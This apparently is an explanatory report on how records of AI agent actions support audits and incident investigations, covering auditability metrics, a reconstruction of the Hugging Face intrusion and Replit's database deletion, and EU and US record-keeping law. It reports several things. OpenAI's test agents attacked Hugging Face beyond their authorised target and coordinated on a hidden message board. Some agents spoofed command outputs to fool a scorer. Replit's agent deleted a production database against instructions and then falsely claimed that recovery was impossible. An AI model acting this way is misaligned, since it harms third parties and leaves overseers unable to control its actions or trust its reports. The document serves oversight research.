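|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read Harrow's contract | Gathering | 3 of 4 | Agent and Alice |
| 2 | Read the price list | Gathering | 3 of 4 | Agent and Alice |
| 3 | Read Harrow's customer record | Gathering | 3 of 4 | Agent and Alice |
| 4 | Change the discount | Update | 3 of 4 | Agent and Alice |
| 5 | Try to send an email | Blocked attempt | Not logged | |
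| 6 | Ask Alice to approve a new draft | Approval | Not logged | |
| 7 | Alice approves | Approval | Not logged | |
| 8 | Pass the draft to the mail assistant | Sending | 2 of 4 | Agent and Alice |
| 9 | Look up the buyer's address | Sending | 2 of 4 | Mail assistant only |
| 10 | Send the email | Sending | 2 of 4 | Mail assistant only |

The company also has three rules. Nobody may use the price list for a sales request, no discount may exceed 20%, and a person must approve every email to an outside address. The log is enough to check the first rule, because it shows the agent opening the price list for Alice. It isn't enough to check the other two, because it doesn't record the new discount, the email's recipient, or whether a person approved the email.

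| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 7 of 10 actions | 0.70 |
| Record fidelity | (4 × 3/4 + 3 × 2/4) / 7 | 0.64 |
| Phase coverage | 3 of 5 phases | 0.60 |
| Gap burden | Actions in the two missing phases | 3 |
| Policy decidability | 1 of 3 rules | 0.33 |
| Attribution completeness | 5 of 10 actions | 0.50 |
| Integrity strength | An ordinary database table | Level 0 |

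Coverage and fidelity have to be considered together. If the company deleted entries 8 to 10, fidelity would rise to 0.75 because the metric excludes actions missing from the log, but coverage would fall to 0.40. A log that kept only the name of each tool would have full coverage but very little fidelity.

Under the paper's definition, a run is auditable only if all seven metrics meet their thresholds. A company therefore can't make up for an unprotected log by recording more fields. But Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and most of the metrics are averages over many actions. If a log omitted only the Harrow email out of 1,000 actions, its coverage would still be 0.999. Policy decidability is closest to what an investigator needs, since it counts questions that the record can settle, but it depends on which rules the company lists.

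The denominators are also hard to establish in practice. To calculate a coverage of 0.70, someone has to know about the three actions missing from the log. Engineers who script a test run know this, but an investigator working only from the log does not. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for phases, because a record with no approval in it may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody logged the approval. A company could estimate coverage in normal operation by comparing the agent's log with the mail gateway's.

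Nian and colleagues argue that any sixth dimension would either reduce to one of the five or, like privacy, limit how a company may collect evidence, but they admit that they have no formal proof. Two of the questions in the Harrow case fit the five dimensions poorly. No metric directly measures whether the record shows what the agent relied on, although Nian and colleagues propose replacing the chain of responsibility with a graph of which component influenced which when an outcome has several contributors. Nor does any metric measure whether the record contains what the company would need to undo the action, such as the old discount.

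The paper condenses the framework into an "Auditability Card" for developers, with one question for each dimension and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. The card requires no calculation, so a developer could fill it in today. The sample card, for the Aegis gateway, states that the record of upstream delegation is partial and that Aegis cannot recover missing logs.

### What 617 security findings measure

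No one has applied the metrics to real agent systems, where they would be most informative. Nian and colleagues instead ran Agent Audit, their tool for finding security weaknesses in code, on six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model.

The paper treats this as a conservative sign that the projects are not auditable, on the grounds that a system with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. This inference is weak because a tool's input checks don't determine what it logs. A tool that accepts any input could still log every call in full. The 617 figure also isn't a lower bound on the number of gaps in the projects' records, because a security weakness doesn't necessarily mean that evidence is missing.

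Raw counts from such a tool can also be far too high. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, a later version of Agent Audit produced 680 findings and classified 615 (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of these arose because OpenClaw trusts its plug-ins by design, so this rate may not apply to the six projects. In those projects, 134 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier.

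A direct test would run each project on a task with a known list of actions and calculate the metrics from the resulting logs. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured all five dimensions on any single deployed system and that all their evidence comes from their own tools and open-source projects.

### Which facts can a system record?

Solozobov, an independent researcher, starts with a fixed list of facts about a decision and checks which of them a record can supply. The list comes from *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), which proposes a standard record for automated decisions. The record's six groups of fields cover a decision's context, logic, boundaries (such as a threshold for refusing a payment), signs of quality, any human override, and timing.

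*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) applies this list to four kinds of system. A group of fields counts as "fillable" if the system produces the information by design and "partially fillable" if someone has to add logging or analysis. The remaining groups are "opaque" if the information exists inside the system but nobody can extract it, and "unfillable" otherwise.

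| System | Fillable | Partially fillable | Unfillable or opaque | Share fillable | Score with half credit for partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Machine learning combined with rules | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Machine learning with human review | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Teams of AI agents | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

A more automated system can leave more evidence. A fraud system that combines a learned score with fixed rules does better on reconstructability than one in which people review the scores, because the rules leave an explicit threshold and a reason for each escalation, while a human reviewer may leave neither.

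The zero for agents applies to teams of agents that pass work to one another, not to a single agent with a fixed set of tools, and it describes what those teams produce without extra logging. Solozobov expects that recording each handover, its limits and its results would make four of the six groups partially fillable. That would raise the half-credit score from 0.17 to 0.33, but the stricter score, the share fillable, would stay at zero because added logging never counts as "by design".

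The ratings are also one person's judgements, and at least one is debatable. The logic of a conventional machine-learning system is rated fillable because anyone with the saved model can reproduce its output from the same input. The logic of agents is rated opaque, partly because language models choose words at random. Yet Pakhomov and Nijkamp got repeatable answers from a model on a system they controlled. If the logic of a self-hosted agent were rated fillable, agents would score 0.17 and tie with machine learning under human review. Solozobov notes that changing a single rating could produce such a tie but could not move agents ahead.

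### The container fallacy

Solozobov uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that a trace can answer a particular question just because the trace exists. The pilot study *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examined six trace formats for this problem, all of which record agents' activity in some detail. The policy behind a decision was fully recoverable from the formats used by Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith and OpenAI, but not at all from Anthropic's messages, Google Vertex traces in OpenTelemetry's format, or Model Context Protocol messages.

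One person rated only one example for each combination of format and property, so the split isn't enough to show that three vendors keep better records than the other three. But it does show that buyers can't assume traces will contain the policy just because a product page mentions "tracing". In the Harrow case, a complete list of tool calls might still lack the rule on who may see Kestrel's price.

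*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) tries to quantify the fallacy. It considers six kinds of record, including signed delegation tokens and tool gateway logs, and assumes that an auditor gives a score of 100% whenever the record exists. It then compares that score with the percentage of synthetic scenarios in which a neighbouring fact was fully recoverable. For delegation tokens, the neighbouring fact was the action that followed, which was recoverable in 76.4% of scenarios, so the "overclaim" was 23.6 percentage points.

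That figure is weak evidence about delegation tokens. The auditor's 100% is an assumption, and the 76.4% comes from the same scenarios whatever the kind of record. Audit trails for model development had the same 23.6-point overclaim only because the comparison used the same neighbouring fact. Gateway logs and marks hidden in text both scored 45.7 points for the same reason. The argument that one kind of record does not cover everything next to it is sound, but the percentages add no evidence for it.

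### A maturity model and its averages

The same paper sets out a way to score a whole decision. Software sorts the available evidence into seven properties: the inputs, the policy, the identity and authority behind the action, the limits on what the agent could do, its reasoning, the action, and the state afterwards. The score is the average of their weights:

completeness = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₇) / 7

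A property gets 1 if the record contains it fully, 0.5 by default if partly, and 0 if not at all. The agent's reasoning always gets 1. Solozobov argues that auditors should check the "authorisation envelope" (what the agent knew, what it was allowed to do and which outputs were possible) rather than try to reconstruct the model's internal reasoning.

The software scored 140 synthetic scenarios, 20 for each of seven kinds of system. The "one system" column covers runs that stay inside software with structured logging, and the other column covers runs that also use outside tools.

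| | One system | With outside tools |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Several agents | 67.5% | 53.6% |
| Agent with human approval | 94.3% | 79.3% |
| Conventional decision software | 100.0% | |

These percentages aren't measurements of real systems. Solozobov wrote both the scenarios and the scoring software, and built the expected weaknesses of each kind of system into them. He lists this "self-fulfilling" design as the most serious threat to the paper's results. The experiment shows that the method can run from start to finish, which is all he claims for it.

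The software also had difficulty finding the decisions it was meant to score. An agent's activity is continuous, so the software has to identify where one decision ends and the next begins. Its F1 score on this task was 0.84 for a single agent inside one system, but 0.13 for several agents. If the software puts the boundaries in the wrong places, it may assign evidence from one decision to another.

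Solozobov also scored three public incidents involving destructive commands by coding agents, using published accounts instead of the original logs. Each had two properties that were fully recoverable, two partly recoverable and two missing, plus the automatic credit for reasoning:

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1) / 7 = 57.1%

The missing properties were the policy and the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. Solozobov asked what rules had authorised the destructive action in these incidents, and none of the three records contained the answer. The 57.1% score does not show this. A record that lacked only the policy would score 86% and be just as useless for answering that question.

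The credit for reasoning makes the figure even harder to defend. It is meant to reflect an authorisation envelope that an auditor can check instead of the reasoning, but the paper classes the envelope as unrecoverable in these incidents. Without the credit, each incident would score 42.9%. The weight for partial evidence is also a guess. With the credit kept, the score could range from 42.9% to 71.4%, depending on whether partial evidence counts as zero or in full. The score also did not distinguish between sources. An incident known from an anonymous forum post got the same 57.1% as one to which the vendor had responded officially.

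The maturity levels in the title avoid the problem with averages. Each property gets its own level:

1. **Ad hoc:** staff assemble evidence by hand after a challenge, which takes days or weeks.
2. **Process-attested:** the organisation has documented controls, but reconstruction is still manual and takes hours or days.
3. **Property-instrumented:** the software records the property by design, and reconstruction takes minutes or hours.
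4. **Sufficiency-tested:** someone has tested the records against a list of questions.
5. **Continuously attested:** the organisation monitors the quality of its evidence and gets an alert when it falls.

The overall level is the lowest level of any property the questions depend on. If the company had level 4 records of who acted but level 1 records of its policies, it would be at level 1 for a dispute that depended on both. Solozobov has not rated any real deployment, because the thresholds between levels are still uncalibrated.

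### Scoring the evidence behind a safety test

In July 2026, *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) extended the approach to tests of AI agents before release. Two such tests might both report that a monitor caught every attack, but only one might have saved what the monitor saw. The proposed metric has eight properties, which include the agent's actions, its permissions, the monitor's view and signs that the agent knew it was in a test. Each property p has a fixed list of required items:

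r(p) = required items present / all required items

The headline score is the lowest r(p) among the properties that a claim depends on. Suppose the claim is that a monitor would have caught the Harrow email, and the record has all four items on the action, two of the four on permission (the request and the verdict, but not the rule or the person behind it), and one of the three on the monitor's view. The headline score would be 1/3, whereas the average would be 0.61. Using the lowest score is better than using the earlier weighted average because the missing information about the monitor's view could defeat the claim by itself.

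However, the software that Solozobov released doesn't calculate this score. It checks twelve other fields, gives each 1, 0.5 or 0, and averages them.

| Input | Origin | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding session | Real, public | 0.458 | Insufficient |
| Web research task | Real, public | 0.458 | Insufficient |
| Log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software | Real log, with a stand-in for the model | 0.667 | Conditional |
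| Example in Inspect's style | Written for the demonstration | 0.833 | Conditional |

The full range of 0.458 to 0.833 therefore depends on an example that the author wrote. The two public traces had the same score for different reasons. One did not identify any scorer or monitor, and the other had gaps in its raw messages and tool calls. Solozobov points out that nobody collected those traces as evidence for a release, so their low scores are not a criticism of the people who shared them.

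Two of the twelve fields don't measure the trace. The person running the software supplies the purpose of the test, and the software adds a statement of what the score can't establish. Without these two fields, the coding session would score 0.35 instead of 0.458.

None of the scored traces met the conditions for a replay. This result is meaningful for the three real inputs, because none identified the exact model version or had any notes on the policy in force or on how to rerun the decision with something changed. The hand-written example could not have passed, because the software gives those notes at most half credit and treats half credit as a gap. The software also does not yet check most of the six conditions in the paper's design, such as whether anyone could recreate the original tools and their side effects.

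The final demonstration used two synthetic versions of the same billing conversation. The raw version scored 0.542. The other scored 0.667 because it added an exact model version, a description of the scorer, a named monitor and recorded scores. A release check passed the second version but blocked the raw one because it lacked a required scorer or monitor identity, not because of its score. Under a stricter setting, the second version would have failed too.

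A companion check measures coverage, the share of risky actions that the monitor scored. In a synthetic payments run, the monitor scored one of three actions, for a coverage of 33%. When the team counted as risky only the two actions that changed something, coverage fell to zero, even though the record was the same. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list of actions counted as risky.

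### Counting questions instead of fields

Another way to compare records is to check whether each can be used to answer the same questions. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes software that turns a goal into a plan and saves a "decision artifact" explaining the choice. The artifact records the goal, the policy versions, the circumstances, the options considered and the reasons for rejecting some of them. In the Harrow case, it might show that the software considered and rejected a fixed email template, which an ordinary trace would not show.

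Chernov compared these artifacts with the log of an admission controller, which approves or refuses one proposed change at a time. All six audit questions could be answered from the artifacts, but only two from the log. Chernov chose the questions and designed the artifact, so the high score is not surprising. An admission controller also has no alternatives to record, so questions about them could not be answered from its log. The more persuasive result is that every decision could be worked out again from its artifact alone, although this is much easier for fixed policy rules than for a language model's choice of words.

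The part that applied the policies had a fairer test, because other people had written the policies and published the right answers. Its decisions matched the published verdicts in all 42 cases that Chernov could express in the software's rule language. Those cases covered 28 of the 49 policies in the collection. This is evidence that the software applies those policies correctly, but it doesn't show that investigators would find the artifacts useful.

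Access to records matters as well as their content. In *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, Lim (2026) simulated 1.35 million payment-dispute cases with different levels of access. In the simulation, complete logs helped a company understand what had happened, while access to traces and control over the model's version improved diagnosis after an incident. Lim presents the simulation as a check on the concepts, not as evidence about real payment systems.

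### Does a higher score lead to better investigations?

No study has shown that a company with a higher score on any of these measures is more likely to reach the right answer after a real incident. The scores have been useful mainly as lists of what to look for. Solozobov acknowledges that the required items in the July metric are the author's choices, and plans a benchmark in which two people independently label 20 to 50 real traces for each format. Agreement between them would make the labels more reliable, but would not show that the labelled fields are the ones investigators need.

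A stronger test needs runs whose answers are already known. No established benchmark of this kind covers an agent's complete provenance, meaning who authorised each action, what the action depended on and what it changed. Such a benchmark is hard to build because researchers would have to plant the answers, for example by putting a different price in each source, and replay the runs repeatedly to confirm which source the agent had used.

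They could then remove parts of the records, score what was left and give it to investigators who did not know the answers. Janssen's planned experiment comes closest to this. The results should separate wrong answers from "cannot determine", because a fuller record might make investigators more confident without making them more accurate. A score would be worth relying on if it predicted the share of right answers for new cases better than a count of the fields in the log did.

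A company can try a small version of this test without waiting for a benchmark. It could script ten runs of its own agent, some with a withdrawn permission or a wrong price, and ask a colleague who hasn't seen the scripts to work out from the records what happened. If the colleague can't tell which runs had valid permission, the company has found a gap in its records that it can fix.

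## What have investigations of real incidents been able to establish?

Investigators of a real incident have no script to check their answers against, but two cases show what they have still been able to establish. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live production database. Both cases are well documented because they were serious and became public, so they can't show how often investigations of agents succeed.

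### Two companies with different records

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in software. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but many found each other through an improvised message board on an internal OpenAI service. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them took part in the attack.

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack on its systems from a log of the attackers' actions containing more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026. It ran an open-weight model on its own machines because hosted models had refused to process the attack data. The company concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but according to SecurityBrief UK, it did not yet know which model the system used.

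OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' reasoning and tool calls, but had not connected them to the attack. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents on its own systems, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found one of OpenAI's server names and the same storage account.

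Hugging Face could not have identified the model from its own log, but OpenAI could have done so from its transcripts, which already contained the attack. The week's delay happened because no one had looked at them.

### What METR received and how it counted the agents

OpenAI then invited three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

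At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked in it for the agents that wrote them. They found the writers of only 3 of the 15 messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and found the writers of 25%, so the set had missed most of the attack.

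In mid-August OpenAI supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location, bringing the total to about 1,300 different transcripts. The investigators repeated their test on 100 random messages. They found the exact step that wrote 93 of them and identified the likely agent for another six. They conclude that the agents in their data wrote "well over 95%" of the board's messages. This is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because with one miss in 100 the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 94.6%. The second set was still clearly far more complete than the first.

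The report's two main counts rest on different kinds of evidence:

- **About 1,200 agents used the message board.** This is close to the number of transcripts that the text search returned, and anyone with the data could repeat the search.
- **About 700 agents joined the attack.** This count comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which read the transcripts and flagged agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials. A stricter definition of joining would give a lower number.

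The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for individual actions. The investigators estimated those from times that happened to appear in an agent's input, such as a tool's response. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the largest error was about nine hours. An ordinary trace would have recorded the time of each action.

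GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. It was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it had missed a large amount of data in one analysis and invented differences between datasets in another. They expect that other errors remain, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately.

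### Authority was the easier question

One of these errors concerned authority. An attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The model reviewing the transcript did not make this deception clear. When the investigators asked for a second review, the reviewing model wrote that the first review might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacking agent had approval from the message board. That approval came from other agents, which had no authority to grant access to Hugging Face.

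The investigators could answer the basic question of authority from the task instructions, which allowed each agent to use one specified weakness against one target. Some agents acknowledged this limit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators checked 10 to 30 transcripts for agents that had concluded the attack was an intended part of their task, and found none.

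The investigators found it harder to establish which agent had directed which. Agents on the board assigned work to one another, called for pauses and vetoed plans, but any of them could post under any name. After one accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some began to sign their messages. Nineteen agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but it gave that agent no authority over the others. The investigators had to trace each unsigned message by searching the transcripts for the step that sent it.

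The agents also used valid credentials that belonged to Hugging Face's users, so a log that recorded only the credential would have linked the agents' actions to the wrong person. The two reports give different counts of how many of these credentials the agents first found. Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14.

### Transcripts with false outputs

In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that prints the word "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had arranged for a different command to run in its place. The investigators found clear evidence of such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The agents did this to fool an automated scorer that they expected would read their transcripts.

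All the substitutions the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and they found no case of an agent successfully changing an earlier entry. However, a more careful forgery would be harder to detect, and their first search for deception had missed this technique.

OpenAI writes that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, who published without having seen OpenAI's report, write that the false outputs appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a separate log, but neither report explains this.

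A hash chain would not have exposed the substitution, because the false output was in the record from the start. A separate record of which programs ran on the machine might have exposed it, if the agent could not alter that record too.

Other evidence was missing for more ordinary reasons. The agents' working environments sometimes reset, which erased evidence of an estimated 3–4% of what they did after finding the board. One agent found messages it had written but had no memory of sending. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough access to delete messages. The investigators think deletions are unlikely to have materially changed their copy, but can't rule it out.

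### Why the motive is less certain

Wijk and colleagues state that about 700 agents took part in the attack, but they are less certain about the motive, writing that it "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but mistakenly thought that the scorer would reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI was not using such a check. Many agents hoped to find details of the scorer at Hugging Face.

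The investigators used a model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their transcripts. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration | 44 |
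| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully and consider these two reasons hard to tell apart. OpenAI emphasises the second, describing the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Based on the table, at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both labels, so the two accounts seem compatible for most agents.

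The investigators could have tested the motive by rerunning agents from the point just before they joined the attack, telling some of them how the scorer really worked, and counting how many still attacked. But they had no access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They had to rely instead on the agents' written reasoning, which can omit what influenced a decision.

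OpenAI's figures on the tasks provide some indirect evidence. Of the 898 tasks in its ExploitGym evaluations, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The association is strong, but OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work. Agents given these tasks probably ran for longer, so the figures don't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of extra time.

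### What OpenAI and Hugging Face could undo

OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected systems. Hugging Face replaced credentials and reported no evidence of tampering with its public models. But the agents had downloaded four of its private code repositories, which replacing credentials could not undo.

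An incomplete clean-up can also leave a way back in. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in an OpenAI system and used it to regain administrator access. To prevent this, OpenAI would have needed a list of everything the earlier agents had left behind as well as a record of their actions.

### Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. He posted screenshots on X in which the agent wrote that it had deleted his production database while that instruction was in force. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

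The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, saying that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that every version was gone. Lemkin later reported that the rollback had worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post on X that the agent had deleted production data. He added that Replit had backups and that users could restore an entire project with one click.

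The agent's account was therefore right about the deletion and wrong about the recovery. Its confession to the deletion may have made its claim about recovery more believable, but the two needed separate checks. The state of the database could confirm the deletion, while someone had to look at Replit's saved versions or try to restore one to check whether a rollback was possible. If Lemkin had taken the agent's word about the rollback, he might have given up data that he could still recover.

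The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" after its database queries returned no results. It produced this explanation afterwards, and no saved version of the database could confirm it. Nobody has published a rerun that tests it.

On authority, Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it existed only as text. The agent still had the technical access to change the production database, so the database accepted the command. An investigator who saw only the database's permissions would have concluded that the agent was allowed to act, and would have needed the conversation to learn that it was not. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, which removes the access instead of relying on the agent to obey.

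The public evidence is much more limited than in the Hugging Face case. It consists mainly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots and Masad's reply, so outsiders can't compare the agent's description of the command with Replit's logs.

### What better records would have changed

| Additional record or access | What it could have settled | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| The exact time of every tool call | The order of events across OpenAI's agents | Why each agent acted |
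| Transcript hashes that OpenAI had lodged with an outsider at the time | Whether anyone changed the transcripts before METR received them | Whether the original entries were true |
| A secured copy of the research model for reruns | How often agents would have attacked under different conditions | What moved one particular agent |
| A list of restore points in Replit's interface | Whether Lemkin could recover the database | Why the agent deleted it |

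The second row matters because OpenAI held nearly all the evidence about its own agents. It assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction, but they could not check this independently. According to The Decoder, METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones.

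More records would probably not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI already had warnings. On 27 June, after an automated alert, its staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. In early July, a second investigation found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weakness it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board.

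OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate when it already knew what to look for, and it does not report how often the monitoring raises false alarms. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which may matter more than the new monitoring.

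## What do laws and courts ask of records of AI actions?

OpenAI decided which transcripts METR received. Laws are starting to limit that kind of choice. Some require companies to create and keep certain records before anything goes wrong, and a court can order a company to hand over the records it has.

### Five duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its main record-keeping duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These are AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit (Annex III). An agent that writes sales emails is probably not high-risk, but if the company also lets it sort job applications, that use is listed in Annex III. The Act calls the firm that built the system the provider and the company that uses it the deployer.

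| Duty | Who has it | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | A design that lets people understand the system, override it and stop it | Same dates |
| Monitoring and log-keeping (Article 26) | Deployer | Competent overseers, monitoring, and at least six months of logs | Same dates |
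| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use | 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | Explaining certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026, Annex III only |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, set the later dates and attributes them to late standards and late national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, so no harmonised standard yet specifies what a log should contain.

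The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that duties the new regulation does not address keep their original dates. Mahale argues that this leaves a sixteen-month gap in which people have a right to an explanation but nobody has to keep the logs that could support one. *Article 86* entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A deployer without logs might be able to offer only the agent's own account, written afterwards.

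Applicants may not yet be able to use this right, despite the date. The postponed part of the Act includes the article that classifies systems as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts most systems that were on the market before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that rejected an applicant in October 2026 could therefore argue that it owed no explanation.

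Even after 2027, the logging duty will let providers decide much of what to record. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, and to monitoring by the provider and deployer. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and has no such list for an agent that sorts job applications. The biometric logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

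The deployer's duty to keep logs also has a gap, because it applies only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If a company rents its agent, the provider may hold most of the logs. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the provider's post-market monitoring plan, including a voluntary template. This deadline is more than a year after the monitoring duty's formal start.

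### Could a person have stepped in?

A system can log every event and still leave open whether human oversight was possible. Here is an invented log from the company's hiring agent, which warns Dana, in human resources, before it rejects anyone:

```
14:00:00  score_application  applicant_212  reject
14:00:05  notify_reviewer    Dana           delivered
14:02:05  send_rejection     applicant_212  ok
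```

The log shows that Dana had two minutes' notice. She could have stopped the rejection only if she also had the authority to cancel it and enough information to see that it was wrong.

| What Dana needed | What the log shows | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The software sent her the warning | Her permissions at 14:00, including whether she could cancel a rejection |
| Information | The warning arrived | Its text, and the documents she could open from it |
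| Time | There were 120 seconds between the warning and the rejection | Whether she was on duty, what else she had to review and how long a cancellation takes |

The condition on time is simple to write down. If the warning arrives at time n, the reviewer needs r seconds to read it and decide, the stop takes s seconds to work, and the action takes effect at time e, she can intervene only if:

n + r + s ≤ e

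If Dana needed 90 seconds to decide and the stop took 10, she had 20 seconds to spare. But if 30 warnings had arrived together, she would have had four seconds for each. An investigator who looked at only one applicant's log would not see that the warnings had arrived together.

Janssen, whose criterion covers this kind of question, considers the oversight duty a stronger basis than the logging duty for expecting such records. A record that can't show whether someone could have intervened can't serve as evidence that oversight was effective. However, a staff rota, a copy of the permission settings and a timed test of the stop button could supply most of the evidence, so it doesn't all have to be in the log.

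*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns companies against relying on an organisational chart. It recommends recording the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where the reviewer can escalate a problem, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

People disagree about how often a company needs this evidence. In *Article 14 at runtime*, posted on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that oversight of agents requires evidence for every consequential action, because a series of harmless-looking calls can add up to a data theft. For each action, software would record whether it allowed the action, denied it or sent it to a person, and why. It would also record how uncertain its risk estimate was, because an estimate of 0.4 with a range of 0.35 to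 0.45 calls for a different response than the same estimate with a range of 0.15 to 0.85.

Remy Wehrung replied that the company should first have to justify giving the agent those permissions together, and that banks do not review every keystroke. Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool for such records, answered that banks do score every transaction and refer a few to staff. Both points seem right. The oversight duty requires measures in proportion to the risk, so a person need not approve every action. But a company that never records what its agent did cannot check whether the permissions were sensible.

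### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful AI models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. Both laws cover severe events involving a developer's models, so neither would require the company to report the email to Harrow.

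A law can set a deadline for reporting incidents without specifying what logs must contain. California's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that knew roughly what had happened could complete the form without a record of any tool calls.

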